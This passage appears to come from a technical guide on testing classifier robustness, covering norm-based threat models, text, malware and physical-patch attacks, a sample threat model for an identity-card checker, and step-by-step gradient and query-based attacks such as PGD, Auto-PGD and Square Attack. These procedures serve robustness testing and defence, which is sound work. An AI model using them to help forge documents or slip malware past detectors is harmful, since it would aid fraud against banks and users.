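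The paper's abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but in the results that gap is 11.2 points. The 23.5 points are the full drop from L∞ accuracy to accuracy under the norm where the classifier does worst. The average over the norms is 12.3 points below L∞ accuracy. Talluri lists four L1 budgets between 1 and 10, and five each for L2 and L∞, but does not say which produced the result. Any classifier will fail if the budget is large enough, so the size of the gap means little without those values. Talluri also used only one L1 attack, and a stronger one might have lowered the L1 accuracy further.

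Tests with stated budgets give a much larger gap. Scionis and colleagues report AutoAttack results on 1,000 images at the customary limits. One of the strongest models, trained against L∞ changes, scored 67.8% under L∞, 71.1% under L2 and 11.3% under L1. Eleven CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ changes averaged 60.7% under L∞ and 10.2% under L1. (This excludes a twelfth model, which was designed to reject doubtful inputs and scores zero without that option.) A model trained against L1 changes also did worse under L∞ (35.5%) than under L1 (52.0%), and two models trained against L0 changes scored zero under L∞.

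Accuracy under the worst single norm can still overstate robustness, because different images may fail under different norms. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single Lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, therefore also count an image as correct only if it survives each of the L∞, L2 and L1 attacks. They call the combined set of permitted changes the union. They took a network trained against L∞ attacks and trained it for three more passes through the data, alternating between L∞ and L1 attacks.

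| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Trained against L∞ | After three more passes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.7% | 82.7% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| L2, 0.5 | 59.8% | 68.1% |
| L1, 12 | 7.7% | 48.7% |
| Union of all three | 7.7% | 42.2% |

After the extra training, the union figure is 2.1 points below the lowest of the three separate results. Much of the L1 weakness in the table seems to come from the developers' choice of which perturbations to train against, since this short extra training removed most of it. The training also lowered clean accuracy by one point and accuracy under L∞ by about four points.

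Whether a developer needs the L1 test depends on the attacker. An attacker who uploads image files can easily add a few bright dots, so a developer who allows faint changes across the whole image but rules out the dots should have a reason. Otherwise, the robustness claim should cover both kinds of change.

### Words that keep the meaning

In text, the attacker replaces, adds or deletes words rather than changing pixel brightness, and the threat model has to require that the changed text still deserves the same label. Testers often check this with an automatic similarity score. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) found in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* that such a score can be misleading.

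One study tested an attacker that sees the classifier's probabilities but not its weights. The attacker tries replacement words suggested by a language model and keeps those that push the classifier towards the wrong label. The study ran this attack against three classifiers on five tasks, including fact-checking and rumour detection. On fact-checking, the attack succeeded on practically every text, and the automatic score for preserved meaning was between 0.81 and 0.84 out of 1.

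Human raters read a sample of the altered fact-checking texts, 96% of which targeted a classifier that had already been adversarially trained. They judged that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. If an alteration changes the meaning of a factual claim, the classifier may be right to change its label. Counting only the texts that kept their meaning would cut the attack success rate from about 100% to about 7%.

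The classifier may still have been vulnerable on the other 93%. The language model proposed words that fit the sentence, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. An attack restricted to synonyms might have succeeded far more than 7% of the time. The rating shows that the attack made changes its rules prohibited, but it doesn't measure how robust the classifier is.

Limiting the share of changed words would not have solved the problem, because a single "not" can reverse a claim. A small percentage can also be many words in a long text. The news articles were the longest texts in the study, at about 1,970 words, and the attack replaced an average of 4.8% of their words, or roughly 95 per article.

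The question put to the raters also matters. *LBA* (2026), which describes an attack for tight query limits, had ten volunteers label the sentiment of 50 altered texts per attack and dataset, and measured how often they still gave the correct label. Keeping the label is a looser condition than keeping the meaning, since a film review can lose a plot detail and remain just as positive. It is the right condition for counting a sentiment classifier's errors, but an attacker who wants to spread a particular message must preserve that message.

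### Programs and records that still work

Malware has to keep doing its damage after the attacker disguises it. Detectors usually work from a list of features that another program extracts from an app, such as the permissions it requests. If a tester edits this list directly, there may be no working app that matches it, and the result would then overstate what an attacker can achieve. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, alter the Android apps themselves. Their threat model requires the attacker to use transformations that are available, preserve what the app does, keep the app plausible, and make changes that survive the detector's preprocessing.

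They meet the first two by allowing only additions. The attacker cuts pieces of code out of harmless apps and grafts them into a malicious one, which keeps all its suspicious features and gains many innocent ones. The researchers used 224,965 apps from Google Play, tested detectors over a 30-month period after the training data, and ran five families of attack, from black-box to white-box. None of the attacks got any malware past MalSets, the researchers' own detector.

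This result depends heavily on the threat model. The researchers built MalSets so that adding features can never lower its malware score, which in principle rules out evasion by addition. They acknowledge that attackers can also remove or obfuscate features, but leave both out of the test. Restricting the attacker to additions is sensible, since deleting code may break the malware. But a buyer who reads "never evaded" without the threat model would also expect protection against removal and obfuscation, which nobody has measured.

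Programmers can also rewrite code without changing its behaviour. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) applied 16 such edits, one at a time, to 2,732 functions and tested two defect-detection models on the results. The predictions changed in 49% of cases. Only four of the edits, which affect spacing, comments and code that never runs, could be applied to every function, and some could be applied to just three functions. The 49% includes predictions that went from wrong to right, so it is not an attack success rate, and the study did not search for the most damaging edit. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that four other edits lowered one model's performance by only 0.1% on average, though most models lost more. When a test uses a fixed list of edits, the result depends heavily on which edits are on the list.

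For data in tables, such as loan applications, the altered record must still be valid. For example, an applicant cannot have started work before being born. *CaFA* (2025) builds such rules into its attacks and also tries to keep the attacker's effort low, because attackers usually care about money. The phishing study measures the budget entirely in cost to the attacker. Cost matters more in practice than distance, but the tester has to estimate prices, which can change after the test.

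### Patches and stickers in front of a camera

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign can change the part it covers as much as they like, but cannot choose the distance, angle or light from which a camera will see it. The threat model therefore limits the size and position of the sticker and lists the viewing conditions.

For *The Outline of Deception* (2025), researchers designed patches for the edges of traffic signs, printed the altered signs and photographed them from several distances and angles. With full access to the sign classifier, their attacks succeeded close to 80% of the time. The success rate stayed about the same across angles and fell with distance. The signs were printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs, so the distances are hard to apply to real roads. A sign three times as wide would look the same size from three times as far away.

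Distance also affected the results in experiments with object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used 540 phone images of a printed patch. The detector's average precision, a combined score for finding and locating objects, was 60% at the closest range and 85% at nine metres.

Distance also causes errors without any attack. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) tested a detector on photographs of cut-outs of people with no patch, a random patch and an adversarial patch. The detector had more trouble with all three as the camera moved away. A tester who photographs only the adversarial version would blame the patch for errors caused by distance. The paper also found that the patches performed erratically, and suggests that lighting and losses in the camera contribute.

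Physical tests tend to use few trials. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. If the true success rate is 80%, 20 trials give a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so modest differences between positions may be due to chance.

These studies also average over conditions, while robust accuracy depends on the worst one. A camera in a moving car photographs a sign many times as it approaches, so the right measure depends on how the car uses those readings. If one wrong reading can trigger braking, the tester should count an approach as a failure when any frame is wrong. If the car acts on the majority of readings, the tester should score the majority reading.

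### A threat model for a card checker

The bank from the earlier example uses a classifier to label uploaded photographs of identity cards as genuine or forged. The classifier's developer could fill in the threat model as follows, using invented numbers, with one column for a realistic forger and one for a stress test. The forger's column has no ε because only the bank's staff and software have to accept the picture, and nobody compares it with an original. The middle budget in the stress test comes from ImageNet because card photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10 images.

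| | Realistic forger | Worst-case stress test |
|---|---|---|
| System | The version due for release, with the bank's resizing and compression of uploads | The same |
| Goal | A forged card labelled genuine | Any wrong label |
| Knowledge | General design of the classifier; a home-made copy trained on similar cards; sees only "accepted" or "rejected" | Weights, code and preprocessing |
| Queries | 100 per forgery: five for each of 20 accounts | No limit; the tester records the computing time |
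| Permitted changes | Any edit that leaves the name, number and portrait readable and that two bank employees pass as an ordinary photograph | Up to 4/255 per pixel value (L∞), repeated at 2/255 and 8/255 |
| Test inputs | 1,000 forged cards not used in training | The same 1,000, plus 1,000 genuine cards |
| Counts as a failure | The classifier accepts the original forgery or any altered version within the query limit | The original label is wrong, or the attack finds a permitted change that makes it wrong |
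| Figures to report | Share of forgeries rejected, before and after the attack | Clean and robust accuracy at each budget, separately for forged and genuine cards |
| Outside the test | Printed cards held up to a live camera; tampering with training data | Patches, rotations and changes above 8/255 |
| Repeat when | The classifier or query limit changes, or the weights leak | The classifier or its preprocessing changes |

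## Attacks that follow the classifier's gradient

The stress test in the card checker's threat model assumes an attacker who has the classifier's weights and can calculate the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, using one forward and one backward pass through the network. White-box attacks use these slopes to change the pixels in ways that increase the loss, while staying within the budget. They differ in how they update the pixels and which loss they use. Changing only the loss has shifted one model's measured robust accuracy by almost 40 percentage points.

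### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda photograph is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs the weights, an image x, its true label y and a budget ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L(x, y) is the gradient of the loss at the original image, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. The tester clips the result to the range from 0 to 1 and checks whether the classifier's label has changed.

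FGSM calculates the gradient once, at the original image, and uses it to move the full distance. In a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, the gradient changes as the image changes, so FGSM can overshoot a region of errors and land on an image that the classifier gets right.

Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attacks. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. At a budget of eight brightness levels, the network correctly labelled 56.1% of the test images under FGSM and 45.8% under an attack with 20 smaller steps. Testing with the one-step attack alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten points.

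FGSM does much worse when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) used the best ε for each image, but FGSM still made the classifier predict a randomly chosen wrong class for only 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images. A version with many small steps succeeded on 100% and 99%, respectively.

A network can also become good at resisting FGSM without becoming robust. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained on images altered by FGSM. Around the 13th pass through the training data, its accuracy suddenly rose under FGSM and fell under a ten-step attack. A tester who ran only FGSM would have recorded the collapse as an improvement. *Fast is better than free* (2020) argues that training with FGSM can work, but reports that in such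 failures accuracy under a multi-step attack drops to 0% on the training images. It proposes running the multi-step attack on a small batch during training and stopping when accuracy falls.

Carlini and colleagues advise testers never to use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) as the only attack. They add that its inventors proposed it to demonstrate how linear neural networks are, not as a strong test.

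### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps than FGSM and recalculates the gradient after each one. Despite its name, the attack raises the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss. The tester supplies the same inputs as for FGSM and also chooses a step size α, a number of steps and a number of restarts. A run within an L∞ budget goes as follows.

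1. Pick a random starting point by moving each pixel value a random distance of at most ε.
2. Calculate the slopes at the current point, and move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the budget. Any value more than ε from its original goes to the nearest permitted value, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes to 0 or 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

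In symbols, with Π for the projection, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

For an L2 budget, the attack usually uses the gradient, scaled to length 1, instead of its signs. The projection then shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer.

A restart repeats the whole run from another random point. The image counts as a failure if any run causes a misclassification. PGD therefore takes far more computation than FGSM. With 100 steps and five restarts, a test on 10,000 images can take five million gradient calculations, compared with 10,000 for FGSM.

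### Two steps by hand

Take a classifier with two classes and only two features, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Let s be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other class, and suppose that

s = 0.5 + x₂ · (10x₁ − 4)

The label is correct as long as s is positive. With two classes, cross-entropy rises whenever s falls, so the attack changes the input to lower s. The slope of s is 10x₂ for the first feature and 10x₁ − 4 for the second.

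The original input is (0.5, 0.5), where s = 1 and the slopes are 5 and 1. The budget is ε = 0.2, so both features must stay between 0.3 and 0.7. FGSM lowers both features by the full 0.2 and reaches (0.3, 0.3), where s = 0.2. The label is still correct, so a tester who stopped here would count the input as robust.

Now run PGD with a step size of 0.15 from a random start at (0.45, 0.55).

| Point | x₁ | x₂ | s | Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ |
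|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| After step 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| After step 2, before projection | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.875 | | |
| After step 2, projected | 0.30 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 5.5 | −1.0 |

Both slopes are positive at the start, so the first step lowers both features. The second slope then becomes negative, so the second step raises x₂. It also lowers x₁ to 0.15, which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to 0.30. The score is now −0.05 and the label is wrong. A third step would reach (0.30, 0.70), where s = −0.2, the lowest score within the budget.

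FGSM failed because it used the slope at the original input to choose which way to move x₂, and that direction was wrong once x₁ was also lowered. If the score had been linear, the slopes would have stayed the same and the single step would have been enough.

### Choosing the steps and restarts

Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust MNIST network, whose clean accuracy was 98.8%, with several versions of PGD at ε = 0.3. With 40 steps of size 0.01 and a single start, accuracy was 93.2%. Increasing the steps to 100 lowered accuracy to 91.8%, while keeping 40 steps but using 20 starts lowered it to 90.4%. Doing both lowered it to 89.3%, further than either change alone.

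For some networks, extra steps make almost no difference. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack took 100 steps. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, ran 100 steps from 1,000 random starts and got 52.9%. He used 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so some of the drop could be due to the choice of images.

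Restarts matter less when a tester only wants to know which of two models is more robust. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models that use ordinary attention with models that use differential attention, a newer type. Three random starts per image raised the attack success rates but didn't change the order of the models. A developer who has to report an absolute figure still needs restarts, because a single start can understate the attack success rate.

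The smaller the step size, the more steps an attack needs. With a budget of eight brightness levels, a pixel value can range over 16 levels, so seven steps of two levels cannot quite cross that range. Mądry and colleagues used these settings for training and 20 steps for their hardest test. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses the still common settings of 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget ε, with three random starts.

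Carlini and colleagues suggest checking whether a run is long enough by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the attack succeeds more often. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect white-box attacks to need up to 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite cases that needed a million. They also recommend at least ten random starts. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run 1,000, so a low step count saves the tester time but doesn't reflect a realistic limit on the attacker.

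The step size is harder to settle, because the best value depends on the model. Croce and Hein ran PGD with three step sizes on the same set of published models. These two CIFAR-10 models gave opposite results at 8/255:

| Step size | Robust accuracy, first model | Robust accuracy, second model |
|---|---|---|
| ε/10 | 44.5% | 67.4% |
| ε/4 | 45.6% | 66.8% |
| 2ε | 48.8% | 57.3% |

A tester who always used small steps would have overstated the second model's robustness by ten points. With a step of 2ε, every pixel value with a non-zero slope moves all the way to one end of its allowed range. Croce and Hein compare this to an informed random search, and suspect that it works better on models whose loss is too irregular for ordinary gradient ascent. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that the best step size and the number of steps needed differ substantially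 between defences.

Adding more attacks of the same type doesn't solve this. For example, the basic iterative method is PGD without the random start, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* warns that attacks this similar are unlikely to give very different results.

### The Carlini-Wagner loss

Cross-entropy measures how little probability the correct class gets, but an attacker only needs some other class to overtake it. Carlini and Wagner proposed a loss that measures this directly. In its untargeted form it is

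CW = (highest logit among the wrong classes) − (logit of the correct class)

If the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, and the image is a cat, the loss is 1 − 2 = −1. The loss is positive exactly when the classifier misclassifies the image.

In its original form, the attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t. For L2 distance it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

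where δ is the change to the image and f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t. The constant c sets how much a wrong label is worth compared with a small change. If c is too small the attack never leaves the original image, and if it is too large the attack makes a needlessly big change. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for c separately for each image, with 20 trial values and 10,000 steps for each. A further setting, κ, makes the attack keep going until t leads by at least κ, which is useful when the attacker wants an altered image to fool other networks too.

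"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compared seven versions of f, the loss term that moves an image toward the target label, on MNIST. The logit difference succeeded on every image and needed an average L2 change of 3.47 to reach a random target. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time but needed 4.35, because its slope is about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the point where the label changes. If c, the weight on f, is large enough to get the attack moving, it is far too large later on.

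The attack's main drawback is that its many trials make it slow. Carlini and Wagner report that it is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks. The L∞ version also needs a different distance term, because penalizing only the largest change can leave the attack alternating between two pixels without making progress.

When the perturbation budget is fixed, a tester can run PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss instead of cross-entropy, but this doesn't always make the attack stronger. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 30 steps with the Carlini-Wagner loss left 46.8% of the images correctly classified, slightly more than the 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy.

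### Aiming at each wrong class in turn

An untargeted attack can spend all its steps moving towards one wrong class and miss another that it could have reached. A tester can avoid this by running a separate targeted attack for every wrong class and counting the image as a failure if any of them causes an error. This takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 but would take 999 on ImageNet, so Croce and Hein target only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image.

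One paper compared targeted and untargeted versions of its own attack on 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of them. For one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 48.4% under the untargeted attack and 35.9% under the targeted one. The comparison favours the targeted attack a little, since it had nine runs per image and the untargeted one had five. On MNIST, where the perturbation budget is much larger, the untargeted attack was stronger on six of nine models.

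### Large logits and vanishing gradients

PGD with cross-entropy can fail completely for a reason that has nothing to do with robustness. The gradient of cross-entropy is

∇CE = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

Here z_y and p_y are the logit and probability of the correct class, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. When p_y is close to 1, every other probability is close to 0, so all the terms are nearly 0.

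If a classifier outputs logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and the gradient is easy to compute. Multiplying the logits by 100 keeps the classes in the same order, so no label changes, but the probability of the second class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so this probability is rounded to zero and the computed gradient becomes zero too. PGD uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, so tiny values would be enough, but when every component is exactly zero, it stays at its starting point.

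Croce and Hein tested how the scale of the logits affects PGD, using a CIFAR-10 network published by Atzmon and colleagues in 2019. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy at ε = 0.031 on 1,000 images, first on the network as published and then with its logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. Dividing all the logits by the same one of these numbers doesn't change the predicted labels. With the original logits, almost all gradient values were zero and the attack had little effect. Rescaling alone made the same attack far more successful.

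Their tests on all 10,000 images indicate the size of the error. The network's clean accuracy was 81.30%. Six versions of PGD with cross-entropy, with different step sizes and with or without momentum, all gave a robust accuracy of 78.94%. The strongest of the same six versions with the Carlini-Wagner loss gave 40.21%. A tester who used only cross-entropy would have concluded that the network was almost immune, and varying the step size would have seemed to confirm it. The network's developers had not made this mistake, since they had reported a robust accuracy of 43.17%.

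Training can inflate logits without anyone rescaling them. Defensive distillation once appeared to cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, often 100, and removes the division when the network is in use. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Their attacks, which use the logits directly, succeeded on every image they tried.

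Dividing a distilled network's logits by the distillation temperature, as in training, made one older attack work again, but FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Rescaling the logits is therefore a useful check, but it does not rule out other forms of gradient masking.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the tester chooses only the total number of steps, not the step size. The attack starts with large steps to explore the whole range of allowed perturbations, and makes them smaller when progress slows.

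The first step is an ordinary PGD step of size η = 2ε. From then on, each step also carries over part of the previous one, which is known as momentum:

z = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) )

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

At each step, the attack computes the point that plain PGD would reach, then moves 75% of the way there and adds 25% of its previous movement. The momentum setting of 0.75 is therefore the weight on the new step, not the previous one. The attack also records the point with the highest loss so far.

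At certain checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step size. The checkpoints are fractions of N, rounded up to a whole step. They start with p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22, and continue with

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06)

Each interval is 0.03 shorter than the one before until it reaches 0.06. With N = 100, the checkpoints come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these is true:

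- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss has not improved since then.

At step 22, for example, the first rule applies if 16 or fewer of the 22 steps raised the loss. The second rule catches attacks that keep passing the 75% test without making progress, such as one that repeatedly raises the loss on three steps and then loses all the gains on the fourth.

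After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the best point it has found, because small steps search only nearby and the area around that point is the most promising. A random restart instead discards the run and begins somewhere else.

Auto-PGD sets its checkpoints according to the total number of steps, N, so a longer run also explores for longer. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD in runs of 25 to 1,000 steps on four robust networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss for every number of steps, while fixed-step PGD levelled off at lower values with all seven step sizes tested.

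A flat loss curve therefore shows only that a run has stopped improving. Models with similar curves can also differ in robustness. Durgule found that on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the average curves looked similar for adversarially trained models with substantially different robust accuracies.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Auto-PGD alone does not cure vanishing gradients. On the network with inflated logits, it gave the same 78.94% with cross-entropy as the fixed-step attacks. Croce and Hein therefore also introduced the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR loss:

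DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

The numerator of the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, as in the Carlini-Wagner loss. The denominator is the largest logit minus the third largest, so multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change the loss. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives −(50 − 30)/(50 − 10), which is also −0.5.

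| Logits | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.14 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100 | 0 after rounding | −200 | −0.5 |

The Carlini-Wagner loss works well with large logits, but it changes with their scale, so an extreme rescaling could in principle make it fail too. The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 while the label is correct and becomes positive after an error. Its denominator also makes the loss higher when the second-highest logit is close to the highest and the third is much lower, so the attack concentrates on the second-ranked class.

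For a targeted attack, the target class's logit replaces the highest wrong logit, and the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits replaces the third-highest. Without the second change, the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the correct class ranked first and the target third.

The DLR loss needs at least three classes, and its targeted version needs at least four. The bank's card checker has only two, "genuine" and "forged", so its tester cannot use either version. The Carlini-Wagner loss is the natural replacement, since with two classes it is the difference between the two logits.

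### Forty-three models compared

Croce and Hein ran fixed-step PGD and Auto-PGD on 43 published models trained to resist L∞ changes, giving each attack 100 steps and five restarts. They tried six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum), and the table shows the one that most often gave the lowest robust accuracy, which used momentum and a step of ε/4. The figures are average robust accuracies, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

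| Loss | Best fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD | Models where Auto-PGD beat all six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Auto-PGD improves the average by only one or two points over the best fixed step size, but it needs no tuning. A tester who had picked another fixed step size could have done much worse. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR made a larger difference, of 4.4 points with fixed steps and 5.5 with Auto-PGD.

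A few models account for most of that gain. With the fixed step of ε/4, one model's robust accuracy fell from 85.72% with cross-entropy to 0.58% with DLR, which alone lowers the average by about two points. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy was the stronger loss, with robust accuracy of 44.81% against 46.30% for DLR. A tester cannot know in advance which loss will be stronger on a given model, so it is sensible to run both and count an image as robust only if both attacks fail on it. AutoAttack does this as part of its four-attack set. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) still describes AutoAttack as the community standard.

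Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This was nearly true for their own CIFAR-10 network. With the cross-entropy loss, switching to Auto-PGD lowered accuracy under attack only from 44.81% to 44.56%, and nine targeted runs with the DLR loss lowered it to 44.28%. However, the conjecture fails for defences that distort the loss.

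A better loss can also save a great deal of computing. Mosbach's attack from 1,000 starts used 100,000 gradient calculations per image and reduced the pre-trained network's accuracy to 52.9%. Croce and Hein's nine targeted runs on the same network used only 900 per image and reduced its accuracy to 54.94% on the full test set. Mosbach's figure comes from a smaller set of images, so the two attacks may be about equally strong.

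Auto-PGD was weaker than fixed steps mainly on models where the extreme step of 2ε worked best. On one of these, a CIFAR-10 model with 92.82% clean accuracy, the fixed-step attack with cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to 61.03%, while Auto-PGD with the same loss reduced it to only 67.77%. With the DLR loss, the fixed-step attack reduced accuracy to 35.15%. Changing the loss or step size helps little when a network's output jumps abruptly instead of changing smoothly, because its gradients then provide little information about where the errors are.

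## Attacks without gradients and the AutoAttack test suite

A tester needs attacks that don't rely on the classifier's own gradients when those gradients are misleading, or when the attacker in the threat model cannot calculate them. The card forger, for instance, sees only "accepted" or "rejected". Such an attacker can calculate gradients on a different model, or try changes and observe the classifier's responses. AutoAttack combines three attacks that use gradients with one that doesn't, because a model that withstands one kind of attack often fails against another.

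### Borrowing another model's gradients

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, runs a white-box attack such as PGD on it, and submits the altered images to the real classifier. The attacker can train the substitute on a similar dataset, or on labels obtained by querying the real classifier.

An attack prepared on one model works better against another the more closely the two models resemble each other. Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network, which had 87.3% clean accuracy, with seven steps of PGD. Using the network's own gradients lowered accuracy to 50.0%. Images prepared on a second network, trained the same way from a different random start, lowered it to 64.2%, and images prepared on an ordinarily trained copy lowered it only to 86.0%. A tester who used only the ordinary copy would have learned very little about the network's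 robustness.

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) used a transfer attack as an extra check on a new type of network built from coupled oscillators. Their substitute was a ResNet-50, a standard image network. A high success rate would have been strong evidence of a weakness, but a low one is harder to interpret because the two designs differ so much. Testers should include at least one substitute with the same design and training method as the target.

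### Square Attack, step by step

If the classifier returns a score for every class, the attacker can see whether a change has helped even when the predicted label stays the same. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses these scores to guide a simple random search. The attacker needs the image, its true label, a budget ε and a query limit. For an L∞ budget, the search goes as follows.

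1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each colour up or down by the full ε, at random.
2. Query the classifier and calculate the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit.
3. Pick a square at a random position. Within it, set each colour to either ε above or ε below the original values, again at random, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
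4. Query the new image. Keep the change if the margin is smaller, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the margin is negative, which means the label is wrong, or the queries run out.

The squares start large and shrink. In AutoAttack's version, they first cover 80% of the image, and that share halves after 10, 50 and 200 queries, then less often. On a CIFAR-10 image, their sides are 29 pixels long at first, then 20, 14 and 10. Large squares make quick progress early on, but once most of the image has been changed in ways that help the attack, a large random change usually undoes more progress than it makes.

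The attack also works on probabilities, since the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits. It would work poorly if the classifier rounded its outputs heavily, because small improvements would not show in the rounded values.

Andriushchenko and colleagues report that the best earlier gradient-free L∞ attack needed 1.8 to 3 times as many queries on average as Square Attack on ImageNet. Square Attack is still usually weaker than a good gradient attack against robust CIFAR-10 models. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein measured 53.10% robust accuracy with Square Attack, about nine points higher than with targeted Auto-PGD. On MNIST, though, Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of the nine models they tested.

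Square Attack is most valuable when the classifier's output jumps abruptly. One such CIFAR-10 model had 79.28% clean accuracy. Auto-PGD reduced this to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with the targeted DLR loss, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44% with 5,000 queries per image. When Croce and Hein allowed 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy on a sample of 500 images fell to 8.0%. The usual limit of 5,000 queries is therefore a compromise to save computation, and a longer search can still find many more adversarial examples.

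Random search also suits attackers who may change only a small part of the image. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to changing a few pixels, patches or frames around the image. The few-pixel version outperformed every attack it was compared with on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, including white-box attacks. One plausible reason is that the attack must decide whether or not to change each pixel, and gradients are a poor guide to yes-or-no decisions.

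### When only the label is visible

An attacker who can't see the classifier's scores usually learns almost nothing from a small change, because the label stays the same. The Boundary Attack, which Wieland Brendel and colleagues published in 2018, starts instead from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as one covered in heavy noise. The attacker moves this image towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong. By repeatedly halving the interval, the attacker can locate the point where the label changes to within 1/128 of the starting distance in seven queries. The attacker then tries small sideways steps to find where the boundary between the two labels runs closer to the original.

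These sideways steps use up most of the queries, since each query answers only one yes-or-no question. The card checker's threat model allows the forger 100 queries per forgery. The first search uses seven, leaving 93 to explore an image with hundreds of thousands of pixel values. The forger would probably do better to prepare many candidates on the home-made copy and use the queries to test which ones the bank accepts. A developer who hides the scores therefore greatly increases the number of queries needed for direct search but does nothing to stop transfer.

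AutoAttack has no label-only attack. A tester with full access can always read the classifier's scores, so the omission matters only for predicting what an attacker who sees just the labels could achieve.

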